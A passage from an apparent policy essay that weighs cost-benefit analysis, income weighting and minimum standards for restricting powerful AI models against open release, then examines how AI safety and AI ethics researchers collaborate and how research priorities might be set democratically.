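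The calculation counts only people alive now, so it leaves out the future generations that dominated Bostrom's argument in 2003. It also treats a launch with a 96 per cent chance of killing everyone the same as one that is certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the rest very long lives. Few people would accept the second. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Poor people gain from faster AI development only if the benefits reach them. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* cites research suggesting that AI could disadvantage countries with plenty of labour and little capital, and might block the usual ways poorer countries catch up.

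A pause could also reduce people's political control. Bostrom warns that enforcing one might require a strong control apparatus that pushes the future in a totalitarian direction. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, where the public sees less of it.

Open release spreads power by letting anyone download, run and adapt a model. But users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Supporters of restriction say that it at least gives people time to prepare. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how restriction affects different groups. Each group obtains an equivalent system some other way, such as by theft or from a foreign competitor, at a rate λ, so the chance that it still lacks one after *t* years is *e^(−λt)*. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, such as the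 volunteers who maintain widely used software. After one year of restriction, attackers have a 39 per cent chance of still lacking an equivalent, and defenders have a 50 per cent chance. On these figures, open release would add more to defenders' abilities than to attackers'.

However, it would help opportunistic attackers most, because they have hardly any other way to get such a system. One compromise is to give selected defenders the model early and release it to everyone later. Defenders get a head start only if their protections are running before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. Suppose defenders need six months on average to get their protections running, and the public release also comes after six months. With Commey's baseline rate for attackers, the chance of a head start is about 52 per cent.

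These rates are assumptions, as are the model's values for local control and dependence on a provider. Commey compares four release policies, and each comes out best for some plausible-looking inputs. The model is therefore more useful for showing what a planner needs to find out than for choosing a policy.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reviews literature in which many papers discuss openness in terms of misuse, and some also discuss who controls AI and who can afford it. One of these warns that open access may itself be colonial if using it costs too much. A clinic might be able to download a model for free but not afford the computers to run it.

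### Adding up costs and benefits

Cost-benefit analysis converts every effect into money and adds up the amounts. To value preventing deaths, economists look at what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use values of about this size.

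The method can justify a lot of spending to prevent catastrophes without appealing to the distant future. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, considers a ten-year American programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than nine billion people alive, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The programme would therefore save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At a cautious $7 million each, these are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years.

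The 0.1-point figure is a judgement by Shulman and Thornley. They think it plausible that, in a large set of imagined worlds that match the current evidence, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. Their best guess is five times higher. Since the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, the conclusion holds even if the cautious figure is too high by a fairly large margin, but not if it is ten times too high.

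They prefer this argument to the longtermist one partly because the longtermist one would justify policies that would get a government voted out. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk. The Global Priorities Institute likewise says that nobody has to be a longtermist to worry about the largest risks from AI, and cites this kind of cost-benefit reasoning.

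Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion for AI alone. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. How much to spend also depends on whether spending works. Jones's quick estimate multiplies three numbers:

*0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%*

The share of GDP to spend each year on reducing an AI risk is roughly the product of three quantities: the proportional fall in the risk for each proportional rise in spending, the risk itself, and the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. Jones's full model gives 15.8 per cent with the baseline figures, and an average above 8 per cent across many simulations. But when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount can be zero. The value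 of life is estimated from decades of data on wages and purchases, while the figures for risk and effectiveness are largely guesses.

In these two studies, people give up some income and become safer in return, but a restriction on AI can make one group safer at another group's expense. *Factoring Equity into Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2021) sets out economists' standard defence of adding gains and losses together. If the winners gain more than the losers lose, the winners could compensate the losers and everyone would be better off. But the test does not require the winners to pay. In *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, Acland and Greenberg (2023) give the example of a policy that is worth $100 to a corporate lawyer and costs a cleaner $90, which passes the test by $10.

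To compare the methods, suppose a government restricts a powerful model to approved organisations. Compared with open release, this is expected to save 1,000 lives by preventing misuse, a benefit of $10 billion if each life is valued at $10 million. It also costs poor users $3 billion, because they lose cheap medical advice, teaching and help with their work. The restriction therefore passes a cost-benefit test by $7 billion.

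That sum leaves out any loss of political control, which has no agreed unit. An economist could ask people what they would pay to keep their say in how AI develops, but rich people would offer more, so the method would value their influence more highly. The method also works best for small changes that people can weigh against other purchases, whereas a permanent loss of influence over governments is large, and people cannot buy that influence back later.

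### Counting poor people's losses for more

Distributional weights correct for the fact that a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The analyst multiplies each gain or loss by

*weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^η*

where η (eta) describes how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If the reference income is $40,000 and the poor users live on $2,000 a year, the weight is 20 at η = 1 and about 89 at η = 1.5. With a weight of 20, the users' $3 billion loss counts as $60 billion, and the restriction fails by $50 billion. The lives need no weight here, because the example already values every life at $10 million, whatever the person earns.

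Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, cites evidence that puts η between 1.2 and 2.0. For someone on $2,000 a year, that means a weight between 36 and 400. Acland supports weighting but worries about a "tyranny of the poor", where effects on a few very poor people outweigh effects on everyone else. Acland proposes capping the weights at 5 for the poor and setting a floor of 0.2 for the rich. With a weight of 5, the restriction still fails by $5 billion.

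The cap is arbitrary, as Acland says. It also suits American incomes, since the weight reaches 5 at about $14,000 a year after taxes, benefits and an adjustment for household size. Economists know little about how much extra money is worth to people much poorer than that, which is a serious gap for a policy that affects the whole world.

Some critics reject weighting benefits by income altogether. Viscusi, in *Why Office of Management and Budget’s (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not*, complains that US guidance from 2023 turned an efficiency test into a tool for redistribution. Under the weights in the draft, $100 of benefits counted as $264 for a person on half the median income and $38 for a person on twice the median. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Distributional Weights Should Be Dropped from the Draft Circular A-4* argues that such a formula would eventually replace judgement. The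 Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025.

Part of this disagreement comes from using weights for two purposes. In *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, Hammitt (2026) says that weights are meant to reflect both the effect of income on wellbeing and a social judgement about whose wellbeing to improve. Acland and Greenberg would use them only for the effect of income, and leave any further priority for the poor to elected officials. I think they are right to separate the two, because evidence can show that a weight of 20 overstates or understates how much money improves poor people's wellbeing, but not how much priority poor people deserve.

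Weights don't help with disempowerment, because people can lose all their political influence without losing any income, and multiplying a loss of zero dollars by 20 still gives zero. If an analyst put a price on lost influence, the formula would give less weight to the loss when a dictator silences a wealthy journalist than when he silences a poor one, for no good reason.

### Limits that no gain may override

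A minimum standard rules out any policy that violates it, whatever else the policy achieves. Acland and Greenberg quote one such proposal, that a regulation designed to save lives should go ahead only if it leaves the poor as a group no worse off. The hypothetical restriction fails this test if poor users get little of the added safety, even if it saves 100,000 lives among richer people.

Regulators can also set a limit on the risk of catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) proposes that they reject any development plan that exceeds this limit, then compare how much service customers would lose under each remaining plan. In its simulations, moving computing power into safety research early reduced risk more reliably than delaying development at a late stage. When safety research was productive enough, one plan met both the risk limit and the deadline, and customers lost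 13 per cent of five years' services.

Minimum standards work only if officials can agree where to draw the line and tell when a policy crosses it. With a 1 per cent ceiling on risk, they would have to reject a policy with a 1.01 per cent risk that lifted a billion people out of poverty, but could allow one with a 0.99 per cent risk that achieved almost nothing. Standards can also conflict. If every policy that keeps the risk low enough leaves the poor worse off, officials have to break one of the standards and need another way to choose which.

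For disempowerment, though, minimum standards work better than monetary values because a planner can write them as conditions. For example, a restriction on AI might expire after a year unless an elected legislature renews it, and organisations that fail the vetting might have a right of appeal to someone other than the developer. Such conditions protect people's ability to challenge and revise decisions without anyone having to put a price on it. Their drawback is that they would rule out MacAskill and Assadi's strong world government even if it removed the risk of extinction, and some people will think that a good reason to relax them.

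### A table without a total

Planners can also list the effects separately instead of adding them up. Acland and Greenberg recommend this where a policy affects both total welfare and its distribution. A combined score can rise because welfare grew while equality fell, or because the reverse happened, and an official who sees only the score can't tell which. Combining unlike harms is also risky. For example, the Delphi scale put a $100 billion loss on the same level as extinction.

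A table for the invented case might compare the restriction with open release and with a third option, in which approved organisations get the full model and poor users get free access to a version with safeguards:

| Effect | Restriction | Restriction plus free safeguarded version | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved, compared with open release | 1,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Loss to poor users | $3 billion | $0.3 billion | None |
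| Cost to the developer | None | $1 billion | None |
| Who decides on access | Government and developer | Government and developer, for the full model | Nobody |
| Can the developer withdraw the model? | Yes | Yes | No |

The third option is better than the plain restriction with or without weights. Without weights, it beats open release by $7.7 billion, compared with $7 billion for the plain restriction. At a weight of 20, it beats open release by $2 billion, while the plain restriction is $50 billion worse than open release. People who disagree about how much priority the poor deserve could therefore agree to drop the plain restriction. Anthropic's division between Mythos and Fable has a similar structure, although Fable isn't free.

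The table does not show whether the third option is better than open release. Someone still has to judge whether 900 lives and the ability to withdraw the model are worth the remaining losses and the concentration of control. Readers may also unintentionally give every row equal weight. If the analyst split poor users' losses into health, education and work, three rows would count against the restriction instead of one.

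The table does at least include political control, and a planner can test how much it matters. The plain restriction passes the unweighted test by $7 billion, equivalent to 700 expected lives. Anyone who accepts those figures but rejects the restriction because it concentrates power must think the concentration is worse than 700 deaths. Many people could say whether they believe that, even if they couldn't put a dollar value on political influence.

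### When a tiny probability decides the result

Now suppose the plain restriction also cuts the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, or one chance in 100,000. In a population of 8.3 billion, that would prevent 83,000 expected deaths. Preventing them is worth $830 billion, which raises the restriction's total benefits from $10 billion to $840 billion. Even with poor users' losses weighted at 20, the benefits now exceed the costs by $780 billion.

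Almost 99 per cent of the benefits now come from a figure that nobody can measure. A government could roughly check the other two figures against records of attacks and surveys of users, but no experiment can show whether a rule on access changes the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 or one in ten million. The standard that protects the poor has the same problem. If people as poor as these users make up a tenth of humanity, 8,300 of the expected deaths would be among them, and the restriction becomes a large net gain for the poor.

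A planner can start by removing the extinction estimate and working out how large it would have to be to change the result:

| Weight on poor users' losses | Result without extinction | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | Passes by $7 billion | None |
| 5 (Acland's cap) | Fails by $5 billion | 0.000006 percentage points |
| 20 (η = 1) | Fails by $50 billion | 0.00006 percentage points |
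| 89 (η = 1.5) | Fails by $258 billion | 0.0003 percentage points |

At η = 1, the restriction passes even if the true cut in risk is only a sixteenth of the estimate. This is weak reassurance, because it mostly shows how small a cut is enough to justify the policy. The weight can also change the result. At η = 2, the top of Acland's range, poor users' losses count as $1.2 trillion, and the restriction fails even with the full extinction estimate.

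The restriction might instead raise the risk of extinction by holding back people who would have built defences against a lethal virus. Suppose it either lowers or raises the risk by 0.001 points. At η = 1, the planner should accept the restriction only if they are at least 53 per cent sure that it lowers the risk. Hardly anyone can judge such a question finely enough to distinguish 53 per cent from 52.

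Rival policies should get the same benefit of the doubt. Supporters of open release could also claim that it cuts extinction risk by 0.001 points, because more people would be able to find and fix dangerous flaws. If both claims are accepted, they cancel out, and the decision depends on the lives and losses that people can estimate. *Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses a related concern, that a regulator might delay or ban a technology after greatly overestimating the probability or severity of a catastrophe.

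Planners should still consider small probabilities. Shulman and Thornley's programme also depends on one, but their figure of 0.1 percentage points is a hundred times larger than the one in the invented case, and it comes with a list of specific measures, such as better vaccines and earlier detection of new viruses. A planner would want a similar account of how restricting access prevents extinction, with evidence for its observable steps. Past releases could show whether attackers or defenders found substitutes sooner, and vetting records could show how many defenders the restriction turned away.

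## Working across separate research communities and deciding who sets priorities

Deciding whether to restrict a powerful model requires people who understand attackers and people who understand what poor users would lose. AI safety has more of the first group, and AI ethics has more of the second. A research programme that covers all four outcomes has to hire from both communities, get them to work together, and settle who decides which questions come first.

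### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is the largest study of collaboration between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety or "algorithmic bias" for ethics, and then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

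They then drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. In this network, 83.1 per cent of links joined people in the same field, a measure called homophily. The study's figures imply that of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 two ethics researchers and 17 one of each. If the same people had paired up without regard to field, about 51 of every 100 links would have joined people in the same field, so the preference for co-authors from one's own field is strong.

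Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors were on 88.1 per cent of these chains. (The abstract gives the figure as more than 85 per cent for 5 per cent of papers, but the results table measures authors.) They conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on so few people. However, when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. The divide between the fields therefore explains very little of the concentration, nearly all of which comes from some researchers having far more co-authors than others.

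The gap is similarly modest when measured by the distance between researchers. Chains of five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random. They connected only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers were apparently harder to reach from one another than from safety researchers.

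The weakest part of the study is how it sorts people into fields. An author counts as purely safety or purely ethics if every keyword match in their papers comes from one list, and as mixed otherwise. By this rule, 51 per cent of authors in the network were mixed. But if there are only two groups, the published homophily figures fit together exactly, so the calculation seems to have either dropped the mixed authors or assigned each to one side. Either choice hides the authors most likely to work across the divide.

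The keywords are also imprecise. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords had a false-positive rate of 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics. The language model removed many irrelevant papers afterwards, but the keywords still determined each remaining paper's field. The study also leaves out preprints, where much safety research appears. It can't detect researchers who read and use the other field's work without co-authoring papers with anyone in it.

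### Four ways of treating the other field

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh looked at what papers say instead of who wrote them. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, which they revised in October 2026, they collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. One was for engagement, meaning how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions. The other was for integration, meaning how far it brings both fields' concerns into one framework. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high gives four modes:

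| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total | A paper on fairness that never discusses safety |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | A paper that covers both sets of risks but not the disagreements between the fields |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | A paper that uses a safety technique to study whose values a system should follow |
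| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | A paper arguing that fear of future AI obscures present harm |

The figure of 95.4 per cent doesn't show how much of the disengagement is deliberate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but a paper on filtering noisy data, which has no particular reason to discuss AI ethics, gets the same scores as one whose authors avoided the subject on purpose. It would help to know how often papers in other neighbouring fields engage with each other, since that rate may also be low.

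Among papers that engage with the other field, ethics papers make up 26 of the 32 that are confrontational, while safety papers make up 38 of the 59 that attempt critical bridging. Three-quarters of ethics papers never refer to safety, while 60 per cent of safety papers never refer to ethics. But safety papers are about twice as likely as ethics papers to fall under coexistence, where they raise ethical concerns without discussing ethics researchers' arguments.

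Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, found a similar asymmetry by reading the public debate. He had expected each side to accuse the other of distracting people, but found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He acknowledges that his own contributions are mostly on the safety side. The asymmetry in papers may partly reflect where each field argues, because ethics conferences publish social criticism, while safety researchers often argue on forums such as LessWrong, which the count of papers leaves out.

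The model's scores are uncertain. To check them, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if they found the reasons persuasive. That raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but their revised scores were no longer an independent check on the model.

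The check also included only 100 papers from the disengaged group. If the model had misclassified just 1 per cent of that whole group, it would have missed about 34 papers, which is a lot compared with 59. Errors of this size might change the exact number of bridging papers, but it would still be true that few papers engage with the other field.

Both studies divide researchers or papers into safety and ethics. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue that this division is misleading because people disagree about many separate questions, such as whether powerful open models are dangerous and whether AI companies' power is undemocratic. Someone can fear rogue AI and also distrust the companies that warn about it. They add that sorting people into opposed camps worsens conflict, partly because it leaves fewer people who could change minds by unexpectedly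 agreeing with the other side. An institute that hires one person from each camp may therefore get less variety than it expects. It could instead ask candidates what they think about particular questions.

### Problems that both fields need solved

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the most practical way to connect the fields is through bridging problems, which are research problems that both fields need solved. One is interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs. Someone rejected by a hiring program needs an explanation they can act on, while a safety researcher wants to know whether a model is concealing a goal. Researchers in both fields use some of the same tools, such as autoencoders, which are networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. They use them to find bias in what a model has learned or to pick out the concepts it uses.

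Ethics and safety researchers also share a concern about benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. About three-quarters of the papers outside the disengaged group, in both fields, discuss how much evaluations can establish. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks never clearly define what they measure. In safety, one team found that a tool meant to detect whether a model believes a statement might only be detecting the word "not" or something similar. Working out what a test result does and doesn't prove would help with both biased hiring and loss of control.

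Both fields also worry about weak governance. Ethics researchers usually ask who is liable when a system causes harm, and safety researchers ask how to keep it reliable throughout its use. Independent audits could help with both. Among papers that try to bridge the two fields, 13 of the 38 from safety discuss public oversight, compared with 1 of the 21 from ethics, even though ethics researchers have studied auditing extensively.

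Safety and ethics research overlap most directly on value learning, or getting a system to learn what people want. Safety researchers have methods for training a model on people's preferences, and ethics researchers ask whose preferences it should learn. About 25 per cent of bridging papers deal with these training methods and 31 per cent with moral reasoning, compared with about 10 per cent of disengaged papers for each. But the subject is just as common in confrontational papers, some of which argue that no one can combine people's conflicting values into a single target. A programme that starts with value learning will find many researchers with views on it, and should expect them to disagree.

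By contrast, joint work has barely touched technical robustness, meaning methods that keep a system working when somebody attacks it or feeds it unusual data. About a fifth of disengaged papers deal with robustness to attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers do. The two communities have reason to study it together, because safeguards can interfere with one another. Some methods that make a language model produce less toxic text also make it more biased against marginalised groups. A joint team could measure whether a filter against biological weapons blocks legitimate questions more often in certain languages. Roytburg and Miller propose a similar benchmark, which a model passes only if it both resists attempts to get round its safeguards and treats groups fairly.

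Research communities may use the same term for different problems. For example, an explanation of an AI system's decision that helps a rejected applicant may reveal nothing about whether the system has a concealed goal. Before funding a joint project, a planner could ask each team to name a result that would change its work. If no single result would change both teams' work, the proposal probably contains two separate projects.

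### Earlier proposals for cooperation

People have proposed ways to reconcile the near-term and long-term sides for years. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that both see themselves as "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, in contrast to researchers who build it for its intellectual interest. They could then persuade more AI researchers to care about society, work on technical problems that arise in both present and future systems, and build AI expertise in government. Baum expected that norms formed around present systems would last long enough to influence how people treat more advanced ones.

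Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that researchers on near-term and long-term concerns need each other's work. Today's policies and collaborations could affect the distant future, and researchers on present harms could use the forecasting of those who study long-term concerns.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), borrowed the legal idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. For example, one group might want independent audits to catch discrimination, and another to catch deceptive models. They can campaign together without agreeing on which problem matters more. Their disagreement becomes a difficulty later, when the auditors can run only ten tests and somebody has to choose them.

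### The case for keeping some separation

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that researchers work together on shared problems, but they leave open whether the communities or their philosophies could or should merge. Separate communities can follow independent lines of research, and a forced synthesis might dilute both. The argument for hedging across a whole field is similar, since researchers who all use the same methods are likely to miss the same things.

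They also see some value in the modes they don't recommend. Disengagement lets researchers get on with technical work and may protect their funding from political fights. Coexistence allows people who disagree deeply to form a coalition and present regulators with a common position. Confrontation can expose whose evidence counts as authoritative and who decides which work deserves funding. Bridging might even weaken AI governance if it smooths over a disagreement that should stay in the open. Some disagreements are about values, and more research won't resolve them.

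This suggests that a broad programme should keep separate teams, each with its own methods and reviewers, and add joint projects on a few problems they share. If a fairness team always needed approval from safety researchers, it would soon learn to propose only work those researchers like. But keeping the teams separate doesn't settle who sets priorities among them.

### Cremer and Kemp's case for democratic judgement

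In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make the best-known challenge to how existential risk researchers set priorities. They argue that one outlook, which they call the techno-utopian approach, has dominated the field. It combines total utilitarianism, a strong form of longtermism, and transhumanism, the view that exploring ways of living beyond present human limits is valuable.

Few people hold all three views. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs. The outlook has nevertheless shaped what the field counts as a disaster. Bostrom's early definition of existential risk included any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By that definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would be an existential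 catastrophe, though many people would call it a success.

The field's narrow membership makes such assumptions harder to notice. Cremer and Kemp write that most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that very rich donors provide a disproportionate share of its funding. This doesn't show that the field's conclusions are false, but its members advise governments, so their values can affect people who don't share them.

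They recommend that scientists study how likely people are to die in a catastrophe separately from the ethical question of how bad extinction would be, and from what kind of society is worth having. They also recommend studying people's vulnerability and exposure to dangers as well as the dangers themselves, and including "response risk", the chance that an attempt to prevent a disaster causes another one.

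Response risk is central to Cremer and Kemp's argument for democracy. The threat of sudden nuclear war helped justify giving one person, the US president, the power to launch a nuclear attack. Bostrom has discussed preventing technological catastrophes by constantly monitoring everyone with wearable cameras and microphones. Cremer and Kemp fear that such proposals could help an authoritarian government take or keep power. They cite a study in which governments that used more emergency powers after natural disasters had higher death tolls, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. The study is suggestive, but some governments may have used more powers because they were already coping badly.

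They therefore want policies to reduce risk to go through citizens' assemblies and wait for wider public approval. They argue that everyone has a stake in humanity's survival, that voters can block extreme measures, and that diverse groups make better judgements. For the last point, they cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page suggesting that a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a more uniform group whose members are individually better.

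The average guess of a group can be more accurate than that of a more expert group if its members make different mistakes. Suppose the right answer is 100. Two experts with the same training both guess 120, so their average is wrong by 20. Two less accurate people guess 70 and 130. Each is wrong by 30, but their average is right. The advantage disappears if the less accurate people all make mistakes in the same direction, or know so little that their guesses are mostly noise. So the argument supports adding economists, public health researchers and disaster planners to a panel of philosophers more clearly than it supports a vote of the whole population on a technical question.

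Their evidence from politics has a similar limit. They point out that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war. These are good reasons to put elected governments in charge of emergency powers, but they don't show that an elected body would choose better research questions.

### Expertise, speed and what the public wants

Critics reply that the same complaint would apply to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Its contributors are far better educated than the average person and probably more worried about the environment, yet hardly anyone wants to replace them with a random sample of the public. The comparison is sound, but it also supports Cremer and Kemp a little, because scientists write the IPCC's reports and government representatives then approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. Experts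 can therefore keep control of the evidence while other people have a formal say in how it is summarized for governments.

Others worry that democratic funding would favour safe and familiar projects. A committee that needs broad agreement may never support unusual ideas, and research on human extinction was once one of them. Private donors are also unlikely to let people with different values decide how to spend their money. This reluctance is a practical obstacle with donors, but a public institute has less reason to share it because it already spends public money.

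Speed is a more serious problem. An assembly needs months to choose members, hear evidence and reach conclusions, and a new model can make its briefing papers out of date before it finishes. That makes it a poor way to decide which model to test this week, but many choices in a research agenda change slowly, such as how much surveillance people would accept to prevent a biological attack. Cremer and Kemp would add that governments that want to avoid scrutiny usually cite urgency. A programme could ask the public about the slower choices in advance, then let its staff act quickly within the limits the public sets.

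Voters do not want to die in a catastrophe, so Cremer and Kemp think they are more likely to support extinction research than to abandon it, as some of its supporters may fear. People tend to oppose the use of nuclear weapons and support action on climate change, and experts often complain that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. But wanting to survive is a reason to work on catastrophes that could happen in one's lifetime, including many that would not kill everyone, rather than to give extinction overwhelming priority. Bostrom's argument for that priority depends on counting people who have not been born and cannot vote.

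The Americans in Hoes and Gilardi's 2024 experiment rated the impact of AI's existential and immediate harms about equally, so they would probably have wanted a programme to study both. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that survey answers about future generations depend heavily on how the question is worded. A planner should therefore be wary of claiming public support for any exact ranking of the four outcomes.

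### Panels, assemblies and affected groups

Expert panels usually set research priorities. They are good at answering the questions they see as part of their field, but they can leave out others. At the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, for example, about 140 people, most of them biologists, agreed on safety rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. They knew the experiments well enough to match the precautions to the danger, and the US government drew on their work in its guidelines. But the organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes largely off the agenda.

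The choice of experts can also affect the result, and may have done so in the Delphi study. A panel drawn from one field will probably rank that field's problems highly, even if everyone acts in good faith. Including equal numbers of safety and ethics researchers would help, but Bristow and colleagues' argument implies that such a panel could still miss views that fit neither camp.

Citizens' assemblies bring together ordinary people, chosen partly at random, and give them time to question experts before making recommendations. They have worked on climate policy in several countries. Cremer and Kemp note that such assemblies have recommended wide-ranging changes, including laws against ecocide, the mass destruction of nature. France's assembly, whose 150 members met over about nine months in 2019 and 2020, showed that ordinary people can develop detailed policy on a technical subject. But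 its influence depended on politicians who had never promised to be legally bound by its proposals, and the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them.

An assembly can also miss small groups who bear much of the harm. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, a randomly selected assembly of 100 people has about a 37 per cent chance of including none of its members. Organisers can reserve places by age, income or region, but they have to know in advance which differences matter. A national assembly leaves out foreigners, even though extinction would affect them too and a biased system may do most of its damage in countries that import it.

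Affected groups can influence research priorities directly through their own representatives. Around 1990, after protests by activists, the main American network for AIDS drug trials gave people with AIDS and their advocates places on its committees. They pressed researchers to study the infections killing patients as well as the virus itself, and the network's research changed as a result. People who live near data centres or have been rejected by hiring software might likewise notice harms that researchers overlook.

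Having representatives of affected groups help set priorities suits research on equity better than research on extinction. Extinction threatens everyone, so no one group can speak for those affected, and future generations can't send representatives. Even for present harms, somebody has to decide which organisation represents a group. An organisation with enough money and staff to attend meetings may differ a good deal from the people it speaks for.

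Each of the three methods suits a different part of setting priorities. Experts can estimate how likely a harm is and whether a project could reduce it. Representatives of affected groups can say which harms are missing and whether a proposed remedy would work in practice. A randomly chosen assembly is best placed to judge trade-offs between groups, such as how much access poor users should lose to make everyone slightly safer.

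A six-person institute can't afford an assembly and probably doesn't need one. It could instead give two of the seven votes on its project committee to people from affected groups, and require the committee to publish its reasons whenever it outvotes both of them. That would cost little, and outsiders could see how often those two members were outvoted and on which subjects. A government institute with powers over AI companies has a stronger duty to consult the public, because citizens have to live with its decisions whether or not they agree with its research.

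## Choosing questions, dividing effort and reviewing the result

Before a project committee can vote on proposals, somebody has to turn each outcome, such as disempowerment, into questions that researchers could answer. *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, a list for people who fund or do research on AI, says that most of the questions worth answering are vague, open-ended and intimidating. For each question, *Appendix 1* therefore covers how people would apply the answer, how a researcher might start, and who is already working on it.

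### What makes a question worth asking

The answer to a useful question could change a decision. One way to find such questions is to start with the decision. *Cause prio cruxes in 2026* includes a prompt that does this: if you were going to receive $20 million and had to give it all away, what would you want to know first?

Decision analysts measure how useful an answer would be by its expected value of perfect information, which is how much better a decision would turn out on average if the decision-maker knew the answer beforehand. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) applies this measure to global catastrophic risks and compares options by cost-effectiveness, so nobody has to put a dollar value on lives.

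Suppose a programme can pay for either defence A, which is certain to prevent 10 units of harm, or defence B, which has a 30 per cent chance of preventing 30 units and otherwise prevents none. B prevents 9 units on average, so the programme chooses A. If researchers could find out in advance whether B works, the programme would choose B if it does and A otherwise. It would then prevent 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16 units on average, so the research could prevent up to 6 more units than choosing A without it. But if B could prevent at most 8 units, the research would make no difference, because the programme would choose A whatever it found.

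The research also has to finish before the decision, and it adds little if someone else would have supplied the same answer. If it has an even chance of finishing in time, its value falls from 6 units to 3. If there is also an 80 per cent chance that another group will publish the same answer before the decision, its value falls to 0.6.

Expert ratings offer some evidence on which AI research could produce results quickly. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate 105 areas of technical research from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability, though each expert rated only a few. An area counted as tractable if another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability, including the security of AI supply chains and ways of getting a model to reveal what it knows. A planner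 whose decision is due in two years should not count on answers from these areas, but one with ten years might start on them now.

The ratings are rough. The top-ranked area, on how new abilities emerge as models grow, got a perfect score for importance from three people. Most of the people invited had written papers in the areas on the list, and they may have rated their own subjects generously. The survey also left out governance and social research, which is a problem for a broad programme. It defined importance as reducing the risk of harm above 100 deaths or $10 billion, so most work on equity would have been missing or scored badly.

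Tractability is also hard to predict. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* reports that the funder now gives tractability somewhat less weight than in its early years, because a problem that looks hopeless in year two may be solvable by year five. The funder still considers who else is working on a problem. For example, cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets roughly 100 times as much research money, so another dollar probably achieves more on tuberculosis.

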